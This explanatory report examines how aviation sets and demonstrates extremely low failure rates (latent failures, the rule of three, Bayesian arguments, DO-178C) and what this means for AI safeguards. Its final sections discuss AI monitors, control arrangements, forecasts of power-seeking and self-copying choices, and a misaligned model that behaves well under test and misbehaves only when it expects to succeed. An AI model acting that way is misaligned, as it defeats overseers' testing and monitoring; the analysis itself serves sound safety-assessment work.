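The manufacturer has to show that failures are independent. The FAA counts any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as a single failure. If a pair of channels had a known 1% overlap, the calculated failure rate would be too high. A single failure could also cause a catastrophe, which the rule forbids however improbable that failure is.

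### Failures that nobody notices

Redundancy also stops working when one channel has already failed and nobody knows. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser. This was a latent failure, meaning one that goes unnoticed. Combined with a later short circuit, it caused the reverser to deploy in flight, and the crash killed 223 people. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposal to amend the rule on aircraft systems, cited the accident to show that the existing rule was inadequate. It also cited near misses, including one involving a fire extinguisher switch that could fail unnoticed and leave a crew unable to put out an engine fire.

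To calculate this risk, engineers need to know how long a hidden failure can last. Suppose that a main channel has a standby, that the standby can fail without anyone noticing, and that mechanics test it every T hours. Just after a test, the standby is known to work. The chance that it has failed then grows steadily, reaching about λ₁ × T just before the next test, where λ₁ is the standby's failure rate. On average over the interval, the chance is half of that. If the main channel fails at the rate λ₂, the aircraft loses both channels at a rate of about

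λ₁ × λ₂ × T/2

If both rates are one in 100,000 per hour, the result depends entirely on the interval between tests.

| Hours between tests | Average chance that the standby has already failed | Loss of both channels, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Testing every ten hours gives a rate of five in ten billion, half the target. Testing the same components every 10,000 hours gives a rate of five in ten million, 500 times the target. The longest interval that meets the target is 20 hours.

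MathPages makes the same point by counting flights. If a hidden failure occurs seven times in the life of a fleet and lasts ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights on which one more failure would be catastrophic. If it lasts 10,000 flights each time, the fleet makes 70,000 such flights.

The FAA prefers a device that signals the failure immediately, or an automatic test at power-up, to a periodic inspection. But a warning device can also fail unnoticed, because a broken warning light looks the same as a working one that is off. The calculation therefore has to include the warning device's failure too.

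When the analysis depends on inspections, the interval between them can become a legal condition. The manufacturer has to include any inspections the analysis makes mandatory in the aircraft's official limitations, and the calculated failure rate holds only as long as airlines carry them out.

### What the rule requires besides the number

The US rule on aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, published in August 2024, amended it. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, and it "must not result from a single failure". These requirements are separate, so a design that meets the numerical target can still break the rule if a single failure could cause a catastrophic condition.

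The ban on catastrophic single failures is older than the numerical targets. The FAA added it to the regulations in 1965 but mistakenly removed it from the section on aircraft systems in 1970. The agency kept the principle in its guidance and in separate rules for flight controls and, from 1977, engine installations. The 2024 amendment restored it for aircraft systems generally, except for a few cases, such as bursting engine rotors, that other rules cover.

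The amendment also added requirements for latent (hidden) failures. If a latent failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the manufacturer must eliminate it as far as practical, or otherwise minimise how long it can last. This doesn't apply if the system would meet its targets even with the latent failure present.

Stricter limits apply where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show all of the following:

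- It is impractical to make the system tolerate more faults.
- Once any single latent failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe, adding up all the active failures that could complete it, is "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1/1000.

The last limit uses the chance of a hidden failure at the end of the interval between checks, λ₁ × T, rather than the average. The standby in the table could therefore go up to 100 hours between tests. At that interval it would still miss the one-in-a-billion target, which applies in addition to the new limits. The FAA explains that a system with a latent probability of 1 in 1,000 needs an active failure rate of about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour to meet that target. If the active rate is 10⁻⁵, the latent probability can be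 no higher than 1 in 10,000.

A design can also meet the overall target, and so pass the old calculation, but fail the new limits in the amended rule. In the FAA's worked example, the probabilities of seven combinations of failures add up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the target. But one hidden failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000, four times the limit. After another hidden failure, either of two active failures would cause the catastrophe, and their rates add up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, about three times the limit.

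The limits match what good designs already achieve. An advisory group of industry experts and regulators recommended "remote" because typical components in redundant systems fail about once in 100,000 hours, and a stricter limit might have forced manufacturers to redesign systems with acceptable safety records. The group also reviewed existing safety analyses and found that hardly any included a latent failure with more than a 1/1000 chance of arising before the next inspection. Most of the group wanted the limit to be "on the order of" 1/1000, but the FAA and its Canadian counterpart objected that this would defeat the purpose of a clear limit, and the rule omits the phrase.

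The FAA had also proposed applying the 1/1000 limit to every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where a catastrophe required four or five failures together. In response, the FAA applied the limit only to pairs of failures in the final rule, and kept it in its guidance as one way of dealing with other cases.

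### Why regulators wanted more than a calculation

The accuracy of a calculated probability depends on whether the list of failures is complete and whether the failures are independent. The ban on catastrophic single failures gives some protection when the calculation is wrong. If a component fails a thousand times more often than expected, the system still has another channel, because the ban rules out designs in which losing that component alone would be catastrophic.

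The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure is. It makes a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not happen, but it does not let manufacturers use a probability calculation to justify it. Otherwise, a manufacturer could calculate a failure rate of 10⁻¹² for a critical part and leave out the backup.

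A ban on single failures isn't enough either, because it doesn't specify which combinations of failures are rare enough to accept. The FAA decides this by using numerical probabilities to supplement engineering judgement.

The limits on latent failures address a different weakness, that an average can hide a few very dangerous flights. With a test every ten hours, the standby in the earlier example has already failed on about one flight in 20,000. On those flights, the risk of catastrophe is 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the target, even though the fleet as a whole still meets it. The FAA calls the risk on such flights "specific risk", to distinguish it from the average risk on a typical flight.

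Uncertainty in the data is another reason for caution. The FAA wants manufacturers to justify their assumptions and data sources, and US accident investigators called for the same after a battery fire on a parked Boeing 787 in 2013. If a manufacturer can't validate a critical assumption, it should either build in extra caution or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were somewhat wrong.

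In a few cases the FAA does not require a probability. It could not define scenarios for assessing escape slides and emergency lighting because the circumstances of evacuations vary so much, so it exempts some of their failures from the calculation and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

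## How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate

One way to check a calculated failure rate is to run the system and count its failures. At the rates aviation requires, the count will almost certainly be zero. How low a failure rate that result can demonstrate depends on how long the test ran.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

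e^(−λT)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that is still believable after a clean run, statisticians ask which rate would have given that run only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

This value, 3/T, is the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test result at that confidence level. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, also works for attempts, so 300 attempts without a miss give an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate.

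Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates three million hours a year.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for the fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
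| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a protective system that handles 4,602 demands (occasions when it has to act) without failing. This supports a claim, with 99% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. At 95% confidence, a single failure during testing raises the 3 to 4.7, which adds about 1.7 billion hours to the test for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour.

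The upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. A system that has run for 3,000 hours without failing might fail once in 1,000 hours on average, or it might never fail, and the test can't show which.

### What the rule assumes

The rule of three requires the trials to be independent, and repeated tests of an AI model often aren't. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares language models (AI models that generate text) using 90 prompts and 9,000 outputs per model. If all 9,000 of a model's outputs were safe, the rule would give an upper bound of one failure in 3,000. But if failures depend mostly on the prompt, the test amounts to closer to 90 trials, and the bound for a new prompt is about one in 30.

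The system must also stay the same throughout the test. When engineers fix a fault, they may introduce a worse one, and failure-free hours from before the fix are no evidence that they didn't. The same applies when an AI developer retrains a model or adjusts a monitor. After any change, testers must start counting failure-free hours from zero again unless someone can show that the change makes no difference to safety.

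Test conditions have to match real use, with each kind of case turning up as often in the test as it will in service. Bishop and colleagues add that whoever or whatever checks the results must recognise every failure. This assumption has become more important as long tests have become easier to run. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back over 20 years of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast computers can now simulate very long tests, but that doubts about the test equipment and the checking then limit what the tests can show. For example, if there is a 2% chance that the equipment hides failures, even an endless test with no observed failures can't give 99% confidence.

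### Two warnings from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 used this arithmetic to argue about what engineers can know. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

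They then considered ways to shorten the test. One was to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In data from an earlier experiment, six fixes took one program from failing on 98% of inputs to failing on fewer than one in 1,000. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough to reach the target. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

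Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained why finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

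Testing faster than real time helps more, but only for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 months. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second. It could help with AI safeguards, because a developer can stage thousands of harmful attempts in the time a real model might take to make one. However, the staged attempts may not resemble the real ones.

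The other hope was to demonstrate a low failure rate through redundancy. Suppose that three teams write separate versions of a program, that each version fails on one input in a million, and that the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent and the program runs once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A moderate amount of testing cannot establish independence either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, testers who ran them for 100 years would probably never see it happen.

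Littlewood and Strigini put the problem as a question about the future. If a system has run for T hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another t hours? They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with evidence. For an observer who begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the answer is

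T / (T + t)

A system that has run for a long time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a billion more is about one in a million.

This result is consistent with the rule of three, though it looks more pessimistic. An observer with the same starting belief ends up 95% sure that the rate is below 3/T. A failure in the next T hours is almost certain if the rate is at that bound and unlikely if it is much lower, and averaging the chance of failure over all possible rates gives one half.

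Littlewood and Strigini conceded that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also asked how strong a prior would have to be. In their example, an observer who wants even odds that a system will last a million hours, after testing it for only 1,000, must have given it a 46% chance before the test. The test raises that chance by only four percentage points.

A good record with earlier products can't easily justify such a prior. If a development method has produced n successful systems in a row, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

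### Combining a justified belief with a clean run

Because the prior matters so much, the assessor should be able to defend it. Experts can rarely say how likely they think each possible failure rate is, but they may be able to justify one or two statements about those probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those statements. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, it considers every prior that fits them and adopts the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

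Bishop and colleagues developed the approach to examine an informal argument they had met in safety assessments. An expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and therefore thinks it safe to treat one in 1,000 as certain. The worst prior that fits the expert's belief puts a 99% chance on a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁵ and a 1% chance on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

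0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

or one in 100, ten times worse than the figure that was supposed to be safe. The 1% of doubt accounts for almost all of it. To support one in 1,000 in this way, the expert's doubt would itself have to be smaller than one in 1,000.

Testing quickly lowers the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 1,000 demands and passed by luck. The worst-case probability has then fallen from one in 100 to about 1.4 in 100,000. Without the expert's belief, the same test gives a much weaker upper bound of three in 1,000. However, further testing cannot bring the worst-case probability below one in 100,000, because the expert never claimed that the system was better than that.

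Another version starts from the probability that the software has no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes this as a theory of how certification works. Development standards give assessors some confidence that the software is fault-free, and failure-free operation adds confidence in case they are wrong. The table shows the large effect on long-term predictions. It compares Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer with assessors who have a justified belief that the software is fault-free, and assumes the worst about how the software would behave if it had faults.

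| Belief before the clean run | Chance of another run as long | Chance of a run ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally plausible | 50% | 9% |
| 50% chance of no faults | At least 83% | At least 59% |
| 90% chance of no faults | At least 97% | At least 93% |

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends the mathematics of these worst-case predictions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* removes the assumption that tests are independent and describes an application to driverless cars.

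All these methods require a representative test without failures and a belief that the assessor can justify before the test. Justifying that belief can be hard, as it was for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the 1990s. The original target for its software-based protection system was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted that figure based on the quality of the development process and an extensive analysis of the software. Representative testing supported it only after they had licensed the reactor.

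Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is evidence that software may be perfect, but not that it has any particular failure rate. They also complained that hardly anyone records how often these practices succeed, or how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. AI developers would find a prior of this kind even harder to justify. Nobody believes a large language model is free of faults, so they would have to start with a belief that its failure rate is below some figure.

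### Pairing a reliable channel with one that may be perfect

Sizewell B also prompted a way to multiply probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The station has two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would claim that it is free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

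Engineers can't multiply the two channels' failure rates to get the system's failure rate, because some demands are harder than others, and a demand that makes one channel fail is more likely to make the other fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoided this problem by considering the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, instead of its failure rate.

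The argument runs as follows:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails, because that channel always acts.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the main channel does.
3. The simple channel is either perfect or not, whatever the demand. A failure of the main channel on one particular demand doesn't change the probability that the simple one is imperfect.
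4. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that the main channel fails multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

For example, if the main channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the result is at most

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million. Demonstrating this directly would take 30 million clean demands, whereas demonstrating the main channel's figure takes only 30,000.

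The first input comes from representative testing, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000. The second is a judgement based on how simple the channel is and how thoroughly engineers have verified it, ideally with a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Rushby think values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for this second input, but acknowledge that nobody has much experience of assessing such probabilities.

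A third input, the probability of a common-cause failure, often matters more than either. For example, both channels might rest on the same misunderstanding of what the system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value and add it to the product, so the one in ten million in the example rises to roughly one in 100,000.

A channel can also meet its specification perfectly and still do the wrong thing. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and began to roll violently. A monitoring system was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data, so the real roll triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays.

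Littlewood and Rushby extended the result to systems in which a simple monitor watches a complex channel, an arrangement similar to AI control. But if an AI monitor has missed even one red-team attempt, its probability of imperfection is one, and multiplying by one doesn't lower the estimated failure rate. A 99% catch rate is not a substitute for a 99% chance of perfection. A simple physical barrier, such as a computer with no network connection, would be a better candidate if engineers can show that it blocks every route that matters.

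### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

Researchers can also get more information from a test of a language model by looking at the probability the model assigns to each piece of text it might produce next. These probabilities can show that a harmful answer had, for example, a one in 10,000 chance, even if the model never gave it. An engineer who watches an aircraft system work normally usually can't tell how close it came to failing.

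Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict problems that would appear only at large volumes of use. For each prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest, and a larger set is likely to contain prompts where it is higher still.

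To forecast how much worse, they converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, even if the test contained only 1,000 prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many kinds of data, but not all.

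In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base models on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

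They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions when given different standing instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it may behave differently when it can act freely.

The forecasts covered volumes at most 1,000 times larger than the test, because Jones and colleagues needed to check them against real results. Popular models handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but Butler and Finelli warned about this sort of extrapolation beyond the range where anyone can check the trend. The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, so it doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model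 or people who find new uses for it.

Researchers have since worked on the related problem of how often a model fails on a given prompt when its answer varies from run to run. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) begins with a small model trained to write a secure piece of code. The model typically makes no mistakes in 2,000 runs, but that doesn't show that its failure rate is zero. Measuring the failure rates before and after training by direct counting took a few hundred thousand runs.

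Their method compares the word-by-word probabilities of the model before and after safety training, then reverses and exaggerates the difference. This produces an artificial version of the model in which the failure is common. In the example, that version failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or about 12%. The probabilities of those failed outputs also show how quickly failures become rarer on the way back to the trained model. If the logarithm of the rate changes steadily along the way, then

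estimated rate ≈ measured rate × e^(−slope × distance)

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the failure rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled runs. Under the rule of three, showing that the rate was no higher than that would require 300,000 runs without a failure. The method requires access to both versions of the model, a clear test for failure, and a failure that becomes common when the training is reversed. It can't find a failure that occurs only on prompts nobody has tried.

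Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, don't use a second version. They pause partly written answers, use the model's internal signals to judge which are heading towards the rare event, and allocate more of their samples to those.

Simply counting failures can also demonstrate a lower failure rate with AI than with aircraft. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports language models' failure rates on simple maths problems at an evaluation size of a million. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.3 in a million. The rule of three would give three in a million, so the paper uses a stricter confidence level. Tests this large are possible because a computer can generate the problems and mark the answers. Judging whether an agent has quietly sabotaged a long piece of work is much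 slower and less certain.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes better ways to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. A model that fails once in 100,000 answers, the upper end of that range, would still fail about 10,000 times a day if it gave a billion answers a day.

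## Design errors and deliberate attacks, for which aviation gives no probability

The one-in-a-billion calculation covers parts that break. Design errors and deliberate attacks can also destroy an airliner, but aviation calculates no probability for either. Engineers deal with design errors by following strict rules for developing and checking systems, and with attacks through a separate security assessment. This affects any comparison with AI, because most AI safeguards are software and the threat may be a model acting on purpose.

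### Why software does not fail like a valve

A valve fails because it wears, corrodes or cracks. Identical valves last for different lengths of time, so engineers can run a thousand of them and calculate an average failure rate. Software does not wear out. If a program contains an error, every copy produces the same wrong result whenever it receives the same input in the same circumstances.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles February 29. If it starts running on March 1, 2016, it works perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fails on February 29, 2020. Applying the rule of three to those hours gives an upper bound of about one failure in 12,000 hours, or about a 1-in-500 chance of failure on any particular day, even though the program was certain to fail on February 29.

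Ladkin and Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor quote, accept that software repeats its errors exactly, but point out that nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that makes it fail. On this view, a program has a failure rate, which is the rate at which such inputs arrive. That rate depends on how people use the program as well as on the code, so it can change even if the code stays the same. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because software that had worked on Ariane 4 failed in flight conditions that the older rocket never produced.

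Engineers can therefore look up a valve's failure rate in a handbook, but not a program's. Rapita Systems, which makes software-testing tools, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, also known as systematic failures. The FAA's definitions also separate the two, since an error may cause a failure but does not count as one. The agency's probability figures apply only to hazards that are "statistically controllable".

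### What aviation does instead

Engineers can find the design errors in a simple system by testing everything it does. The FAA acknowledges that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can list all its possible states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Manufacturers then use development assurance, a required process for designing and checking the system that is stricter when an error would have worse consequences.

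Grazebrook (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a mailing-list post from an Airbus address, explains how the main standards fit together. ARP4754B covers the aircraft and its systems and leads into DO-178C, which covers the software. DO-178C has five levels, each with a list of objectives the developer must meet.

| Software level | Worst condition an error could cause | Limit for that condition, per flight hour | Objectives |
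|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | About 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | About 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | About 10⁻³ | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 |

Level A software has only two more objectives to meet than Level B, and it requires more checks by someone other than the developer. Nobody has shown that this extra work makes dangerous errors a hundred times rarer, so the table doesn't show that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

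At Level A, developers write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and keep records that trace every piece of code to a requirement. They also derive the tests from the requirements. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes how engineers then look for code that the tests never ran. That code may need more tests, or it may be "dead" code that no input can reach, perhaps left over from an abandoned approach.

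Level A also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the software deploys the thrust reversers only when the wheels carry weight and the pilot has selected reverse, the tests must show that the absence of either condition is enough to prevent deployment. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests under this rule, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. The rule makes thorough testing practical but leaves most combinations untested.

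RTCA warns in DO-178C that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". It also declines to give guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the number of defects found, because "currently available methods do not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in Holloway, 2015, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*). The FAA gave its own reason in its 1988 guidance, which it replaced in 2024. The agency considered it "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that might remain after development and testing.

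A fault tree for a flight computer therefore includes a failure rate for its circuits but none for errors in its program. This has the same effect on the calculation as giving those errors a probability of zero. Aviation relies on development assurance to justify leaving them out.

### Does following the process justify a number?

Daniels and Tudor think experience has shown that the process works. When they wrote, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and in nearly 30 years no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178C or its predecessor, DO-178B, failed to meet its requirements.

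That record leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong, and Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, partly because its software followed a requirement to hold back the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs carried weight. The Boeing 737 MAX's software also followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failure.

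They recommend more use of formal methods, which check software by mathematical proof. In a trial on car software with 48 planted errors, human review and two software tools each found all 48. The proof-based tool, made by Tudor's company, was 60–80% faster and found a 49th error that nobody had planted. Proof can also expose requirements that contradict each other or leave cases out, but requirements can be complete and consistent and still be unsafe.

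Eight years earlier, Daniels (2014) was less comfortable with the same record. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels argued that the industry could drop an important practice without realising it, because there were no public experimental data on how well the standard worked.

In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) agree that the service record is extraordinary and that nobody can demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate before an aircraft enters service. But they object to using the record as proof that the next aircraft will be safe. They point out that an appeal to 30 years of experience is a statistical argument, and that Daniels and Tudor make it without the statistics. To estimate the chance that the development process will work next time, someone would first have to show that most systems developed this way had met the target,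 and that the process was the reason.

Even a perfect record would leave considerable doubt. Suppose 50 aircraft types had used the process and all had met the target. By the formula Littlewood and Strigini gave in 1993 for a run of successes, an observer with no prior knowledge would still give the next type a 1 in 52 chance of missing it. They expect any honest estimate of this kind to imply too high a risk of catastrophe over the life of a type, though testing and service experience could then reduce it.

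Littlewood and Strigini also defend statistical testing of software against examples like the leap-year program. They argue that a test is badly designed if it leaves out some of the dates on which the program will run, and that this is no reason to give up testing. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, similarly argues that Daniels and Tudor's examples break the conditions of the statistical model they criticise. Littlewood and Strigini think the simple model works well where the target is modest and the demands are far apart, as with the reactor protection system at Sizewell B. Daniels and Tudor concede that it might suit a simple interlock with no memory of earlier inputs.

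Standards bodies also disagree about whether to assign failure rates to software. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing of software. Its strictest level for a continuously running function requires a rate below one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Ladkin traces the standard's targets to aviation, so it applies aviation-style figures to functions carried out by software, even though aviation standards give no failure rate for software.

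On prediction, Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument. The service record is good evidence about aviation as a whole, which includes backup systems, pilots and the investigation of every accident. Nobody has isolated the contribution of DO-178C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also been unwilling to rely on the process alone. Daniels and Tudor report that it told a meeting it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against an error that disables all the flight controls, although it had set out this position only in a draft.

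### Deliberate attack

The FAA does not count sabotage as an external event, so the average probability per flight hour under section 25.1309 does not include it.

A probability for deliberate attacks would be hard to add, because attackers choose when to act. The standby channel that mechanics test every ten hours has already failed unnoticed on about one flight in 20,000. If the main channel breaks down at random, it will rarely do so on one of those flights. But a saboteur who knew which aircraft had the dead standby could disable its main channel before the standby was repaired. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would then give the wrong answer, even though the channels are physically independent.

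Engineers assess information security separately, using the process in DO-326A and its companion documents. They identify which systems an attacker could reach and classify the worst effect on the aircraft by severity, as in a safety assessment. They then judge how difficult each attack would be and add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. The result is a graded judgement rather than a failure rate per flight hour.

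EASA has had guidance on aircraft cybersecurity since July 1, 2020, according to its *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)*. The FAA has relied on special conditions, which are extra requirements written for a particular design. In August 2024 it proposed a general rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*. The rule would require manufacturers of larger aircraft to assess security risks and address any vulnerabilities they found, according to FLYING's *FAA Proposes New Cybersecurity Standards for Aircraft*.

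On June 1, 2026, Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval and was still issuing special conditions. One set took effect that month for equipment that Honeywell is installing on the Dassault Falcon 900EX business jet. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Hack-Proof Rules for Falcon 900EX Jet*, Honeywell must identify and assess threats to the jet's electronic systems and protect against them, including threats that arise during maintenance.

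Regulators respond to a known weakness by ordering a repair. In February 2026, for example, the FAA required locks on network ports in certain Bombardier aircraft to keep out unauthorised users, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

### Where AI safeguards fit

AI safeguards can fail in all of these ways, but only the failures in the top row of the table resemble those that aviation's one-in-a-billion figure covers.

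| Cause of failure | What the chance depends on | Aviation's treatment | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: a part breaks | When the part gives way | A failure rate | A server fault stops a monitor |
| Systematic: a design error | Which inputs arrive | Development assurance, no rate | A monitor has a blind spot |
| Chosen: a deliberate attack | What the attacker knows and wants | Security assessment, no rate | A misaligned model waits for its moment |

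A monitor built from a language model is much more like software than like a valve. Every copy has the same blind spots, so running two copies gives little extra protection. Unlike most software, a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so it has some probability of failing on each prompt. Its overall failure rate still depends on which prompts it receives.

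Development assurance is harder to apply to such a monitor than to flight software. Developers can control its training data, review changes and keep good records. But training sets the model's billions of internal values, and nobody can trace any of them to a written requirement. Running every line of the surrounding code would reveal almost nothing about what the model has learned.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, note that a standard such as DO-178C can define how much assurance work a given risk calls for. There is no agreed standard of this kind for the most advanced AI models, so their developers have to decide for themselves how much is enough. A developer that says it followed good practice is therefore giving less assurance than an aircraft manufacturer does, even leaving aside numerical estimates.

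A misaligned model could behave like the malicious code that Daniels and Tudor describe, which stays hidden until conditions chosen by an attacker arise. They note that such software may work normally for years and so escape statistical modelling. A model that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed would also build up a clean record. The rule of three assumes that the system behaves in service as it did in the test, but a model that can tell the two apart may behave differently.

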